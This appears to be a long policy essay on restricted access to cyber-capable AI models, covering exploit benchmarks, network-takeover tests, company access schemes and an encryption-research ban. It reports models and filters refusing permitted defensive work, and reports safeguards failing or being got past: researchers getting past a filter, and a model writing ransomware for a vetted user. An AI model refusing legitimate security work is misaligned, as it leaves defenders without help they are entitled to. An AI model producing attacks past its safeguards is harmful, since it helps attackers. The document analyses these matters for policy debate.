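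Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but cures nobody. They say restricting access also delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes the developer's claims harder to check. They want governments to lead a much larger effort to get working tools to hospitals, ports and water utilities. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, similarly call the company schemes important but limited. So although differential access is an argument for restricting a model, some of its main advocates don't think companies should run it alone.

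The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives a reason to check who a model's users are. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security), he argues that doing serious harm with a computer used to require skill, and that AI is giving people the ability without the skill. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, but few of them do it. Schneier thinks this is because the long training that teaches them the skill also teaches them a moral code. Someone who gets the ability from a model has skipped that training and belongs to no profession whose rules they might respect.

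Vetted access could restore some of this. When Anthropic asks a small testing firm for certificates and a client reference, it is looking for signs that the firm's staff have been through the profession. But the theory fits medicine better than hacking. Plenty of skilled hackers work for hostile states or ransomware gangs, so their training can't have given all of them the same scruples. Long training may also deter people who want to do harm quickly, whatever it teaches them. Schneier does not use the argument to defend the companies' restrictions, which he expects to fail in the long term because people will share open models that have none.

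### How dangerous the models are

If the restricted models are not much better at attacking than what anyone can already use, there is little reason to hold them back. Anthropic's best-known evidence that they are better comes from Firefox. Its older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had since patched them. Carlini and colleagues asked both Opus 4.6 and the restricted Mythos Preview to turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

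The difference is very large, but the test was narrow. It measured how well the models exploited flaws Anthropic already knew about, and the exploits worked on the engine by itself. An attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

Another test used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause in about a thousand open-source projects. In about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 got as far as level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

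Mythos Preview also made patches more dangerous for people who are slow to install them, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model cut the time from disclosure to a working exploit from weeks to hours. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows and no source code, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic said its public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off. That weakens the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous and makes the filters on the public models very important.

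Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself. Two sets of academic tests give a better check, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on both. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Chrome. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice through 21 of them, while no other model with the same standard tools did so through any. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but Lee and Brumley verified the results.

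ExploitGym, a test from a group of universities including Berkeley, has 898 flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The standard security protections were off, which makes 157 look less impressive, but not every flaw in the set can lead to a takeover. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that about 65 percent can, based on what the test's creators said, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly 27 percent of those.

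The most independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over. Taking over one of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute later found that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that the earlier version had failed to take over. A model can evidently become more dangerous without getting a new name, and the developer will also be the first to know when that happens.

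These networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The institute therefore drew conclusions only about small, weakly defended systems.

Its newest test, Zero Energy, is harder to discount because it has stronger security and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test still had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

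OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The public can use GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI is relying on those safeguards, rather than on limiting access to a small group, to keep this ability away from attackers.

Sceptics have a better case about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws than about its skill at exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It could not determine how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model and how much from Anthropic's partners spending more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the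 flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but AISLE's result still suggests that the strongest reason to restrict Mythos Preview was its skill at writing exploits.

Evidence of actual misuse includes fewer figures. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at many stages of an attack, from scouting targets to stealing data. In autumn 2025 one attacker deployed malware that used a general-purpose model to write parts of its own code as it ran. Criminals with little skill have made money from AI-generated ransomware. Meserole expects small water utilities, hospitals and local governments to suffer most, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers once ignored.

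That is enough to show that misuse already happens. But Meserole does not say how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, or how much worse they would have been with Mythos. Meserole also speaks for an organisation that the developers support, although its policy is not to lobby.

### Two companies, two policies

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to similar dangers. Anthropic picked about 50 organisations. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It argued that risk depends on the model, the user and how well the company can see what the user is doing. It planned to automate more of its identity checks over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses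 them.

Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK institute had found the two models reached a similar level. Willison (2026) noted that the public could already use GPT-5.5.

The filters on OpenAI's public version help explain the difference, as does Epoch AI's finding that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Still, the difference is a problem for the view that the developer's knowledge settles the matter. Two companies with good information about their own models disagreed about who should have them, and a large part of the disagreement was over which mistake is worse. A short list leaves out defenders whom attackers may attack next. An identity check will let in some people who mean harm, because it confirms who they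 are but not what they intend, though it makes them easier to find afterwards.

The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence for some people's claim that Anthropic was too cautious, because the model's filters were on. The release may show that filters work well enough, which would support OpenAI's policy, but it doesn't show that Mythos was harmless. Ee and Kraprayoon criticise both companies for having no concrete plan to use access to protect the organisations that most needed it.

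### Does knowing first give the right to decide?

Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie accept much of the case for restriction. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they call it sensible to let the makers of the most widely used software patch first, and they think Anthropic is trying to act responsibly. They object that a private company is deciding alone which infrastructure gets protection first, and that when it misses something in a hospital's software, the people harmed will have had no say.

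Knowing about Mythos first gave Anthropic a good reason to hold it back and tell the authorities, but a much weaker reason to choose the 50 organisations. Similarly, a doctor who discovers an outbreak should raise the alarm and isolate the patient, but the discovery does not entitle the doctor to hand out the vaccine.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it could not avoid deciding, because releasing Mythos to everyone would also have been one company's choice, and a harder one to reverse. A company that holds a model back for three months can still release it in the fourth, but it cannot undo attacks that people carry out with a model it has already released. This is a good defence of a delay, but it gets weaker as the delay goes on and the list of exceptions grows.

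Shevlane replies differently to the worry about concentrated power, arguing that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. People who already have money and legal authority may also gain the most. Handcuffs are easy to buy, for example, but the power to arrest people stays with the police. Shevlane would instead share power by putting the developer's controls under outside rules, set by governments or independent bodies. This answers those who want to publish everything, but it also means accepting that the developer should not have the last word.

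Another problem is that the company assesses the danger of its own product. It could exaggerate the danger to make the model seem more impressive, or play it down to sell more. In April, outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic said. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of them so that people could later confirm that it had the evidence at the time. Schneier and Lie complained that it gave no false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered findings.

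In later tests, the academic researchers and the UK institute found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking. This answers part of the complaint, because it means Anthropic had not invented the danger. But none of the tests examined whether Anthropic had chosen the right organisations, or whether its filters stop the right requests.

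## The objection that company judgements are arbitrary

Researchers who dislike the filters on AI models often call them arbitrary, and they use the word for at least four complaints. Some mean that the filters are often wrong. Others mean that the same request gets different answers, and others that a blocked researcher never learns why. Some don't accept that a private company has the authority to judge their work, so they would object even to a filter that made no mistakes. A company could deal with any one of these complaints and still face the others.

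### How often the filters are wrong

Some of the best evidence about real defenders comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from it. The competition permitted all of this work, so every refusal was in some sense a mistake. The three models they tested refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

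The models refused defenders most often when the task resembled an attack. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

These figures are probably too high for the three models tested. A program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", and in a sample of 200 answers it classed 50 percent as refusals, while human readers classed 35 percent as refusals. The models also date from 2024.

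It is also debatable whether a model should have answered all of these requests. To train a team, one participant asked for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The model misjudged the participant by refusing, but its reading of the request was fairly reasonable.

A newer test, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), is designed to separate requests by how much they would help an attacker. It makes three requests about each of 430 flawed programs: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from one to four, giving higher ratings to those that would leave an attacker less work. In one level-one example, an overlong folder name crashes a text editor, and only an expert could turn that into an attack. At level four, an attacker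 only has to swap in a new command or file name. The invoice script would probably be at level four.

Saebo and colleagues counted the explanations and the two lower levels as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, explaining nearly every flaw but refusing to write any proof of concept, however harmless.

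Claude Opus 5.5, which is open to the public, helped with only 37.6 percent of the safe requests. Since it refused every request for a proof of concept, it must also have refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. That is awkward for Anthropic, whose October rules said that anyone could use its public models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Much of the code in this test came from public collections of known flaws, and the filter cannot determine who owns the code it sees, but most defenders' code doesn't come with proof of ownership either.

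The test has limits. Saebo and colleagues ran each model once. They counted a request as refused when Anthropic's system rerouted it to an older model, although a real user might still have received an answer. Each request also started a long task, and a single flagged step could end it.

For the closed models, 99.5 percent of the refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models, so the companies could change most of these results without retraining the models. In twelve cases, a filter stopped Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra only after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files.

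Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, calls the burden of these blocks the "safety penalty". When a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do it by hand, and there may be no time for that during an attack. Cisco Talos cites Hugging Face, whose staff had to switch models during an investigation. It advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates but does not give a rate itself.

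First-hand accounts show what kinds of mistakes the filters make, but they are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about a block than about a question the model answered. The writer of the newsletter AppSec Santa asked Claude Code how a piece of malware stole login tokens, including those for Claude Code, and the filter blocked the question. The writer applied for vetted access at noon, received approval at 3:27 that afternoon, and then got a full answer to the same question. The writer still thought the original block was right, because the filter could check only the request, not who was asking.

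Helton encountered the opposite mistake. After Helton was approved for vetted access, Claude wrote ransomware on request, although Anthropic's rules prohibited this even for vetted users. Helton also found that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". Both cases are from spring 2026, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers.

Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks legitimate work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. The idea is that most tricks get people only slightly past a filter. If the filter starts blocking well before the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past it still ends up with something harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it presented the extra false blocks as a tradeoff for making the model's other abilities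 widely available.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the filters are simply badly made. But it also means that the number of false blocks is partly a choice, and the company making that choice does not bear most of the consequences. Anthropic has shown that it can choose differently: according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it later adjusted the model's biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests.

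### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate filter can block far more honest people than attackers, because there are so many more honest people. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 security requests and 0.1 percent of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest.

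| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The filter blocks 2 percent of legitimate requests, but about 95 percent of the 20,930 requests it blocks are legitimate. A company could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second.

The result depends heavily on what share of requests are malicious. If it were 1 percent, nearly a third of the blocks would be correct. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the companies can only estimate it, because a careful attacker's requests look like everyone else's.

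The example also does not show that the filter is bad. It blocks about 21 honest requests for each malicious one, which is worthwhile if most of the honest users lose a few minutes and some of the malicious requests would have shut down a hospital. But if the attackers just move to another model, the honest users lose time and the filter prevents no attacks.

False blocks can also be concentrated on a small group of users, which an average doesn't show. If most of the million requests are about passwords and software updates, which the filter rarely blocks, nearly all of the 19,980 false blocks could fall on a few thousand malware analysts and penetration testers.

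Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 hands a request to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5 percent, and reported far more legitimate security requests being blocked in tests. The two may disagree because Anthropic's figure covers all sessions, including those of people who never mention security, so it could be correct even if the filter blocked half of all security work.

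To settle whether the filters are too inaccurate, someone would need a representative sample of real security requests and a way to tell, without relying on the text, which came from people with permission. They would then have to report the share of legitimate requests blocked, broken down by type of work, and the share of malicious requests caught. The existing tests do not do this. Campbell and colleagues had real defenders but no attackers. The risky requests used by Saebo and colleagues did not come from people with real intentions, good or bad.

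The companies already have some of the data on false blocks. When Anthropic approves someone for vetted access, it could check what its filters had previously blocked for that person. Nearly all of these would be false blocks, like the malware question from AppSec Santa. The count would leave out people who never applied, but it would still be far better than the share of all sessions.

### Different answers to the same request

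A filter could make few mistakes and still treat similar people differently. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, compared two requests that differed only in their preamble. They describe the requested actions as searching a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords or keys, and then deleting the audit logs. Three leading models refused one request and carried out the other.

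They conclude that companies should judge requests by their technical content, not by users' stated purpose. They propose asking how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the attack would otherwise take, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

Refusing someone who admits to a bad purpose is not arbitrary, since a confession is good evidence. But the models carried out the other request, which is worrying because few defenders have a reason to collect every password they can find and then delete the logs. Linder and colleagues are clearly right on this point, because an attacker can easily leave out the confession.

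Claiming permission can make a model more likely to refuse a request. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6 percent of those that did not. People might mention permission mostly when they ask for something risky, so the researchers rewrote the refused requests without it. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7 percent.

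A company has good reason to ignore such claims, but becoming stricter in response to them penalises honest testers for explaining themselves. *Agentic Security* (2026), a guide for people who build automated testing tools, recommends stating the authorised scope in every system prompt because "it costs nothing". That may be bad advice for some models. Saebo and colleagues added an explanation, such as a client's written authorisation, to a smaller set of tasks. Opus 5.5 helped with 39 of 73 safe requests without an explanation, and with between 27 and 37 when one was added, depending on the explanation. These are small numbers from single runs, but none of the explanations increased the number of safe requests it helped with. GPT-5.6 Terra, however, helped with more of the risky requests when given an explanation.

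The same study also shows how models from one company differ. Saebo and colleagues compared how often each model refused to write the safer and the riskier proofs of concept:

| Model | Refused, safer proofs of concept | Refused, riskier proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
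| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer requests more often than the riskier ones, which is hard to defend under any policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused everything, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, refused very little. A company can reasonably put stricter filters on a more capable model, which could explain the difference between Sol and Terra, but not why the filter on Opus 4.8 blocked safer requests more often than riskier ones.

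A company's judgement can also change from one week to the next. *Agentic Security* describes an authorised testing tool that began refusing work it had done the week before. Nobody had changed the tool's code, but the model's maker had changed its filter.

One such change followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filter and had the model identify several vulnerabilities and demonstrate one of them. The government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and called the work routine defence. It still trained a new filter against the technique, and admitted it would flag more ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic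 was right that the work was routine, the new filter gave programmers more false blocks and hardly any more safety.

The companies' main reply to the charge of inconsistency is that different people can make identical requests. In its July description of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic wrote that legitimate exploit work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. It would block such work for everyone until it could check this. That position is consistent, and vetted access fits it. The question from AppSec Santa got two answers in one day because Anthropic had learned something about the person asking.

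### Refusals without reasons

Anthropic's filter blocked a request from Helton about new configuration options in Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. The notice stated that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", but not which part of the request triggered the block or which rule it broke.

Linder and colleagues make a more general complaint, that published policies often leave the line between permitted and forbidden work implicit and do not explain how their writers weighed the risk of attack against the benefit to defenders. A researcher who doesn't know where the line is can't plan around it or argue that it is in the wrong place. Cisco Talos's practical worry is that a company may move the line without warning and break a defender's tools.

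In July 2026 Anthropic answered much of this objection for Fable 5 by publishing four categories of security work, with dozens of examples. Its filters would allow benign work, such as debugging and analysing logs, and block all high-risk dual-use and prohibited work. They would also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, as part of the safety margin. Anthropic explained some of its harder choices too. For example, it acknowledged that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, but prohibited this because attackers use it so often and it can do so much harm.

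Publishing this much was an improvement, and it let outsiders find problems. One of the categories is hard for anyone to apply. Fable 5's filters were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. But neither researchers nor the filters can tell whether another model could easily find a flaw before they know what the flaw is.

The list also classed taking malware apart as benign. By October, Anthropic warned on its page about vetted access that its filters might interrupt malware analysis on its public models. Either the company had changed its mind or the filter did not follow the policy, and a blocked analyst could not tell which.

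Companies do have a reason to keep some explanations vague. If a filter told people exactly which step had triggered it, attackers could change that step and try again until they got through. But this is mainly a reason not to reveal how the filter works, and naming the category of a block gives away much less. According to *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026), Anthropic will soon show the label "cryptanalysis" to people blocked under its new rule on encryption.

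The secrecy argument is even weaker for decisions about people. OpenAI's support staff could not explain a failed verification in detail, but telling someone "we could not confirm your employer" would help few hackers.

### The ban on breaking encryption

That rule, which Anthropic announced on 8 December 2026, gives critics grounds for all four complaints. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptanalysts look for faster solutions and other weaknesses, partly to find out which schemes people can trust.

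The new usage policy forbids customers to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography deployed in real-world systems". Okeke reports that the ban covers outdated schemes too. The policy also forbids using Claude "to solve the mathematical problems the security relies on", as quoted in Thesis9's *Why Did Anthropic Ban Claude From Breaking Encryption?* (2026). The filters cover today's standard algorithms, the post-quantum ones designed to withstand future quantum computers, and some work on designing secure communication protocols.

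The ban took effect immediately on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Vetting does not lift it, even for organisations in Anthropic's highest access tier. Customers may still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in the code that implements it, replace outdated schemes, and study quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned organisations to switch quickly to newer encryption. Three days later, according to Constantin's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that weaknesses found by their unreleased models had prompted the warning. Both companies said they would stop their models from helping people build attacks on encryption. *Anthropic bars Claude from research to break encryption* (Inquisitr, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that urgent patches for weaknesses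 of this kind had disrupted banks and the Federal Aviation Administration.

TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) quotes a short justification from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. He said that AI's abilities in mathematics and cryptography were improving rapidly, "and our safeguards need to keep pace".

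A better argument for the ban is that broken encryption is harder to remedy than the invoice flaw. Once a shop fixes that flaw, the thief can't collect any more invoices. But someone who breaks an encryption scheme can also read messages they copied years ago, and no patch will protect those. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This may also be why Anthropic made no exception for vetted researchers, since even an honest researcher cannot take back a new method of attack once it gets out.

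The case against the ban is that cryptographers learn what is safe by finding attacks. Anthropic made this case itself in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that company researchers had used Mythos Preview to attack two algorithms. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Cryptographers study such versions, which have fewer rounds of scrambling, to see how much protection the full cipher has to spare. Anthropic called both results "substantial research advances" and said that neither affected any system in use.

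The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the work in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He called the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely won't.

It is unclear whether a customer could repeat that work today. HAWK was not widely used, so the first part of the ban seems not to cover it. But the second part might apply if a new scheme depends on the same kind of mathematics as one already in use. Research on AES looks even more likely to fall under the ban, since an improved attack on the weakened version is a step towards attacking the full version. If Anthropic's own staff can continue this research, the company will be able to check the world's encryption with tools it denies to academics.

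*Restricting AI cryptanalysis blinds public security work* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that the ban will shut out the people who inspect public standards, while well-funded adversaries train their own systems. O'Shei holds that public trust in encryption depends on anyone being able to test it, and also reports an essay in which Paul Grubbs, a researcher at the University of Michigan, warns that treating cryptographic mathematics as a secret capability could repeat the mistakes of earlier export controls. Eylam Milner of the security firm Echo was more favourable, telling Newsweek that such limits "buy time, not safety" but are still a responsible step.

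These reactions come from only a few people in the first days, so they don't show what cryptographers in general think. O'Shei is right that attackers and defenders need the same methods here. But the objection does not address the data adversaries have already stored, which is the best reason for a temporary ban.

Anthropic admits that the filters will stop some permitted work, including number theory, complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers), and the design of new encryption. McCandlish said the company was "working hard to lower the false positive rate". Users can report a mistake with a command in Claude Code.

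The company also estimates that the filters will affect fewer than 0.006 percent of Opus sessions. Most sessions belong to people who are writing code or emails, and a ban on cryptanalysis will never affect them, so we can learn almost nothing from this estimate about how much the filters will affect cryptographers.

Suppose the filters stop 600 of 10 million sessions. Cryptographers and number theorists would lose at most 1% of their sessions if they account for 60,000 of the total, but could lose up to 75% if they account for only 800. Anthropic's estimate is consistent with both cases.

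Counting sessions also doesn't show how many people are affected. The 600 stopped sessions could belong to 600 researchers who each lost an hour, or to 20 whose main project has become impossible. Those 20 will soon stop asking, and the count will then fall even though the filter hasn't improved. A more useful figure would be the share of active researchers in these fields whose permitted work the filter blocked in a given month.

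### Accuracy and authority

O'Shei objects to the rule itself, not to mistakes in applying it. The objection would be just as strong if Anthropic's encryption filter stopped every new attack on widely used encryption and no longer blocked number theorists by mistake. That filter would shut out more cryptanalysts than one that missed some attacks.

Better measurements can't settle who should decide. They could show that a filter blocks 21 honest requests for each malicious one, but whether 21 is too many depends on how much a defender's lost afternoon matters compared with a small chance of a serious attack. Knowing a lot about the filter doesn't make Anthropic's engineers experts on how to weigh those harms.

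Security experts often disagree about what is dangerous. When Saebo and colleagues asked three experts to rate the proofs of concept, pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5 percent of the time. They agreed on whether the request was safe or risky in 82.4 percent of comparisons, so in more than one in six, one expert would have allowed what another would have blocked. A filter cannot be accurate about these cases until someone decides which expert is right.

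Some critics think the companies are especially badly placed to make these judgements. Albert Castellana, whose company GenLayer Labs works on post-quantum cryptography, told Newsweek, "I definitely wouldn't leave it to the companies themselves", arguing that they can profit from fear of their own technology. On the day of the ban, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to police their most dangerous capabilities and called for legal limits. Microsoft sells its own security model, so it has an interest in the rules too.

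Cisco Talos argues that defenders should have what it calls operational sovereignty, in which each organisation sets the safeguards on the AI it uses and has the final say over what that AI may do. This makes sense for a bank or a hospital protecting its own network. It would not work as a rule for everyone, because a ransomware gang would set its own safeguards too. Someone would still have to decide which organisations qualify, which is what the companies do now.

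The companies can reply that they are free to choose their customers and that somebody has to decide until there is regulation. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that the rules "should be codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of the most capable models, which largely concedes the point about authority, at least for the long term. But regulation would not make the filters more accurate, since a legislature could approve a filter that blocks half of all requests to explain a flaw.

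## The objection that selection gives power to the companies and their chosen customers

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who may work without their filters. Some critics think this would give the companies too much power even if the filters never made a mistake. A law could specify what the filters block and still leave someone to choose who may work without them.

These critics object that an organisation with access can find and fix its own flaws before others can. If it sells security, it can also offer customers something its rivals can't. Anthropic and OpenAI can see approved users' work, so they may learn of a flaw long before the people who rely on the software do.

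Axios, which called the two companies "kingmakers", reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The lobbying shows that they valued access, but it is harder to find out whether it worked and what the organisations that got access gained from it.

### Who could fix their flaws first

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it named eleven partners. Four were the technology giants Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon (through its cloud business). Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco make chips and network equipment, while Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are security companies. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, mentioned more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic also declined to name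 the 150 or so it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

The named partners are all American and nearly all enormous. A decent reason for this is that when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it also protects hospitals and shops outside the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water utility could never meet that standard, but it probably runs software from companies that do.

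The best evidence on what the head start achieved is Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of public records of software flaws. Mosk compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed each month and disclosed about two and a half times as many of the most damaging kind. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

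Mosk also found no sign that attackers used the extra disclosures. Attackers exploited about as many of the partners' flaws as before. Because the partners were disclosing far more, the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

That fall is less impressive than it sounds. If a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4 percent. If it discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5 percent, but its customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk thinks the partners were finding flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but the share would have fallen just as far if attackers would never have found the extra flaws. Mosk also could not see whether customers installed the patches.

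The larger problem for the argument about power is that the comparison group consists of Chinese firms, which disclose flaws under different rules and had to use weaker models. They could never have joined Glasswing, so the comparison is weak evidence about a German or Brazilian firm that wanted to join and couldn't. Mosk also made a comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, but had to end it in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

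Mozilla's experience gives a rough idea of what such a firm was missing. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. Some of the difference may come from a bigger effort the second time, but probably not all of it.

Exclusion also harms people who use the excluded companies' products. Mosk's Chinese group includes Lenovo, whose laptops people use all over the world. Anthropic's ban on companies under Chinese control has the effect of deciding whose computers will be safer. The company did not design it for that purpose, since the ban is older than Glasswing.

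### Volunteers and small organisations

Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, mostly got Anthropic's findings rather than its model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of their projects itself. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, according to its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The low number partly reflects timing, because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. They probably needed more people more than they needed access. The model can help with the shortage of people too. Many Glasswing partners use it to write patches, and since October maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals.

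OpenAI runs a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 open-source projects had signed up, including cURL, Go and Python.

Small companies and public bodies have had less attention. Jaya Baloo, the security chief of AISLE, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions widen the gap between these organisations and everyone else. A large bank that can't get the best model can hire more people, but a town council can't. The council would therefore benefit most from a model that does the work of several experts. Baloo's company sells AI security tools, so it has something to gain from looser rules, but her reasoning is sound, at least for the months when access was by invitation. It applies less well to Defense Access, whose main requirements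 are proof of identity and basic security.

### Selling services and products

If an approved firm could resell its access freely, a thief whom Anthropic had turned away could get access by becoming that firm's customer. Both companies therefore limit what approved firms may do for clients.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's staff use the model for a client | Needs approval. The client gets only finished work that staff have reviewed | Open to approved partners |
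| The client uses a product but cannot instruct the model | Needs approval. Defense Access only, and Anthropic retains the data | Open to approved partners, for limited tasks and outputs |
| The client can instruct the model | Not yet available | Access to the model stays with the partner |
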